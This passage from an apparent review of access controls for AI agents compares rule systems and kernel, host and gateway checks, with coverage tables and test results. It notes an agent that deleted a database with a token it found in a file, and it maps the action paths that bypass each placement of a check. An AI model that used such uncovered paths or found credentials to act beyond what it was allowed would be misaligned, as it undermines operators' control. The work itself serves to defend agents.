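Zhou and Zhang's survey from November 2026 compares other systems by what they check and what they rely on. AgentSpec lets people write rules that apply to particular events, such as an attempt to use a certain tool. Progent checks the name and arguments of each call and requires approval before a policy becomes broader. Zhou and Zhang note that written rules protect a system only if they preserve the restriction people intended. That the rules do so is also the main assumption behind LEANGUARD and Sapien.

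| Design | Source of the rules | What the rules can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People, in advance | Events and conditions the system can observe |
| Progent | People in advance, or a model from the user's request | The tool and arguments of each call |
| Intent certificates | The user's request, within existing permissions | The tool, its target and its effect |
| LEANGUARD | A business's policy, with human review | Current records, earlier events and confirmations |
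| Sapien | A model, for each task | The order of calls and the results of earlier ones |

Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on τ²-bench. Changes that broke the rules occurred in 2.6% of runs with Progent and 2.0% with no check, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison unfairly favors LEANGUARD, because the researchers counted violations of LEANGUARD's own rules, so it was certain to have none.

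Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose intent certificates, which, like Sapien's policies, come from the user's request. A certificate is a short-lived record of what the request permits. It can narrow an agent's existing permissions but never extend them. If a user asks the agent to delete record 123, the certificate covers only that record, and a call to delete record 124 fails. If the user asks the agent to find duplicates and delete one, the agent first gets a certificate that only lets it search. It gets another for the deletion after the user has picked a record.

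In 306 trials on invented tasks, no unsafe action took effect under this system. However, it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts for later review in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. Sending many bad drafts to human reviewers could bring back approval fatigue. A stricter version removed the unsafe drafts but completed noticeably fewer tasks.

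## Measuring which actions an access check covers

A refund rule or a generated policy restricts an agent only if the agent's actions pass through the program that applies it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They also advised scepticism about systems that remember the result of an earlier check to save time, since the caller's rights may have changed.

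Agents make this requirement harder to meet because they can often produce the same effect in several ways. An agent might change a customer's address through a named tool, a shell command, a script or a direct request to the service that stores the address. A permission rule for the named tool covers only the first. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted a database with a command-line request and a token it had found in a file. Zhou and Zhang add that one action can trigger effects in other tools, agents and services, which a check on the original call may not cover.

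Mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses the access check, according to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on holding agents to formal commitments. Someone therefore has to find out which actions the check covers.

### Fifteen paths and where the checks sit

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure which actions an access check covers. It lists 15 "action paths", the ways a model's decision can take effect. These include operations inside the host, programs the host starts, network connections, calls to tool servers and delegation to other agents.

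They then worked out which paths a check can cover from each place where developers commonly put one. One of these places is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs rely on to open files, start other programs and use the network. The table counts the paths for each placement:

| Placement of the check | Checked | Depends on the setup | Blocked by a network filter | Not checked |
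|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Inside the host, with or without a gateway | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the paths pass through no check outside the kernel, so gateways and host permissions don't cover them, even when combined. Toyoda and colleagues found that most of the existing products they classified have the narrower kinds of coverage, with gateways the largest group. They place Claude Code's permission modes inside the host, based on its documentation and without counting its sandbox.

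These counts don't show what share of an agent's actions each placement covers. If a support agent did nearly all its work through remote tool servers, a gateway that covers only that one path of the 15 would check nearly everything the agent did. The total of 15 is also partly a judgment. The researchers settled on it in discussions with two AI models, and splitting or merging paths would change the fractions.

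Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining checks outside the kernel gives them more information to inspect but no more coverage, which seems too strong. In their analysis, whether a gateway alone checks two of the paths depends on the setup, but they list both paths as unchecked when the host's permission system is added to that gateway. Adding a check shouldn't remove coverage, so a combination may cover slightly more than they report.

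### What the tests found

To test the analysis, the researchers had Pi, an agent host, replay the same 15 actions under each arrangement. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight were file, process, network and credential operations. No model chose the actions, so the runs were comparable. A second host, OpenClaw, gave the same counts in the one arrangement they tested it in.

A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and guardscope compared this record with the control's log. An action counted as checked if the control had logged a decision about it, and as bypassed if it took effect without one. Before each run, the control had to refuse a test action to show that it was working. If the control logged a refusal for one of the 15 actions, the sensor's record had to confirm that the action never happened.

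| Control | Tool calls checked, out of 7 | Other actions checked, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's gateway, remote tool servers only | Only calls to remote servers | 0 |
| Microsoft's gateway, all tool servers | 7 | 0, but the network filter blocked 2 |
| Pi's permission system, with or without the gateway | 7 | 0 |
| Pi's policy engine | 7 | 0 |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | 0 | 7 |

ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, although 13 have a path through the kernel. A kernel control can check only the events its developers have connected it to, and ActPlane was not connected to the events for some of these tool calls. It also missed one network operation because of a documented gap.

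Pi's permission system and ActPlane checked entirely different actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't run them together. This is the study's best argument for checks at both levels.

The actions represent only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried. "Checked" means only that the control made a decision, so a gateway that approved every refund would get a perfect score for the refund calls it received.

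### What each level knows

When a model calls `orders_refund`, a check at the tool call receives the tool's name, the order number, the amount and possibly the user's request. A check in the operating system may detect only that some program has opened a connection to a certain address. It can detect this for any program the agent starts, but it can't distinguish a refund from a lookup at the same address unless it can also read the traffic.

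*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, therefore treats kernel checks as a backstop. They can enforce fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on contacting a certain address, but they lack the context to determine whether an action fits what the user wanted. The specification forbids vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

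*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied instruction files for programming agents in 64 software projects and found 1,127 rules whose effects a computer system could observe. About 74% of these rules depended on knowledge of the project or the task. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests.

ActPlane fills this gap by having an agent translate such rules into precise ones, which the kernel then enforces. The working agent can add restrictions on itself but can't weaken rules loaded before it started. Some rules block an operation before it happens, while others stop the program afterwards. Only the first kind is useful for a refund, because stopping the program doesn't bring the money back.

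Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three checks that work at the tool call: a model that judges each call, a set of text patterns, and a system that tracks where data came from. They used 38 rules and 190 sample sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and the other checks detected 34–40%. The difference came from cases where the forbidden effect happened inside a program that the tool call had started, since all four did about equally well when the call broke the rule directly.

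The size of that difference depends on how the researchers built the test. Only a third of the violations were direct, so a check that caught all of those and nothing else would have scored 33%. If direct violations are more common in real work, the checks at the tool call would do better than 34–40%. The test shows that these checks miss many indirect effects, but it doesn't measure how often agents cause such effects.

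ActPlane also stopped 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, while the other checks stopped 24 to 28. Nearly all of ActPlane's mistakes came from rules that the translating agent had made too broad. ActPlane increased running time by 1.9% for typical agent work and by up to 8.4% for a demanding software build.

When ActPlane gave the reason for a refusal, agents went on to comply with the rule in 98% of the cases it had detected, compared with 31% when they received a generic error. A kernel check therefore benefits from some of the meaning available at the tool call, even when it doesn't need that meaning to block the action.

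### Giving a low-level check more context

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) try to combine the two levels. Their system intercepts requests that programs make to the kernel while a tool runs. If its fixed rules and earlier decisions don't settle a request, it asks a model whether the operation is safe and necessary. It gives the model the task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the actual operation. The kernel waits for the decision before carrying out the request.

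Of 340 attacks on programming agents, 99.4% succeeded without a defence and 10.6% succeeded with AgentBouncer. When there was no attack, agents completed 72.9% of tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it. One other defence stopped attacks about equally well, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds per task on average, which is acceptable for a programming job that runs unattended.

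About one attack in ten still succeeded. An access check's decision can be wrong even when the check covers the operation and has its context, especially if a model makes the decision.

In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) instead put the whole agent in a virtual machine and check what leaves it. They argue that defences based on a declared set of tools make complete mediation "an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism". In Kairos, a tool call and a script produce the same kinds of file and network operations at the machine's boundary. However, the guarantee holds only if the monitored channels are the only way out, the host computer and monitor work correctly, and the model provider is not working with the attacker.

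The boundary determines where Kairos can stop an effect, and a written policy decides whether it should in clear cases. In many of the other cases, Kairos holds the effect back while the agent continues, until a model or a person decides whether to release it. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking tasks from the previous section, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and agents completed about as many tasks as without a defence.

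Those figures don't measure how much the boundary covers, because AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory and there was no boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that passed each simulated tool call to Kairos, including the tool's name and arguments. The results support Kairos's way of making decisions, but Kairos would have less information about each action in a real deployment.

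### A refund without the earlier checks

A system that monitors every operation on the agent's computer may still miss what happens inside a remote service. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal tasks, 106 of which ended in unsafe behaviour without it. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed included changes inside a service, such as a database edit, where it had a suitable rule but could not observe the effect.

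For a refund, the payment service is where the money moves. Suppose a request to refund £4000 on order 4417 reaches that service directly, with a valid key. The sender could be an agent or a developer's faulty script. Suppose also that the service refuses to refund more than the customer paid, which was £95:

| Check | Applies to a call to `orders_refund` | Applies to the direct request |
|---|---|---|
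| The host's £50 limit | Yes | No |
| The proxy's role check | Yes | No |
| The handler's check of the lamp's price | Yes | No |
| The key's scope, limited to refunds | Yes | Yes |
| The service's £95 maximum for the order | Yes | Yes |

The service refuses the £4000 refund even though none of the shop's own checks ran, but it would still refund £95 for the £40 lamp. Zhou and Zhang describe how a detailed permission can be reduced to a generic credential on its way to the service. The service then validates the credential correctly but has no record of the missing conditions. Here, the permission to "refund £40 for the lamp" has become "may issue refunds".

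The maximum also applies to each order separately. If the shop has 300 recent orders with an average of £60 still refundable, a daily cap at the payment service would greatly reduce the possible loss:

```
limit per order only:     300 × £60 = £18,000
with a £500 daily cap:    £500 a day
```

The cap could delay legitimate refunds after a week of delivery problems, so the shop would need a way to raise it with a credential the agent can't access.

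Saltzer and Schroeder described a protected subsystem, in which only certain programs can access some data directly and all others must go through specified entry points. For example, a payment service's limits apply to every refund request because no caller can change its records directly.

### Reading a claim of "0% unauthorized calls"

A report of no unauthorized calls applies only to the calls that were checked. The role proxy's 0% result, for example, covers tools that models selected from a filtered list. In the guardscope runs, Pi's permission system could have decided all seven tool calls correctly and reported no unauthorized calls, even though the other eight actions took effect without being checked.

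*Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization program with machine-checked proofs, but the guarantee holds only if tools have no effects beyond those they declare. If a refund tool also closed the customer's account, a correct decision about the refund wouldn't cover the closure.

To judge such a claim, a buyer needs to know how many actions the agent took in total and who counted them. A control's own log doesn't include the actions the control missed, so guardscope uses a separate sensor. Toyoda and colleagues suggest that developers publish which paths their controls inspect, along with reproducible results. Buyers would learn more from this than from a percentage alone, but they still wouldn't know how good the controls' decisions are.

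Zhou and Zhang also propose that evaluators examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, in addition to what agents did during a test. An agent may cause no harm in 1,000 trials because it never tried the one request that would have succeeded. The shop could list every key that can issue a refund, every program and person with access to it, and the most the payment service would let each key pay out in a day.
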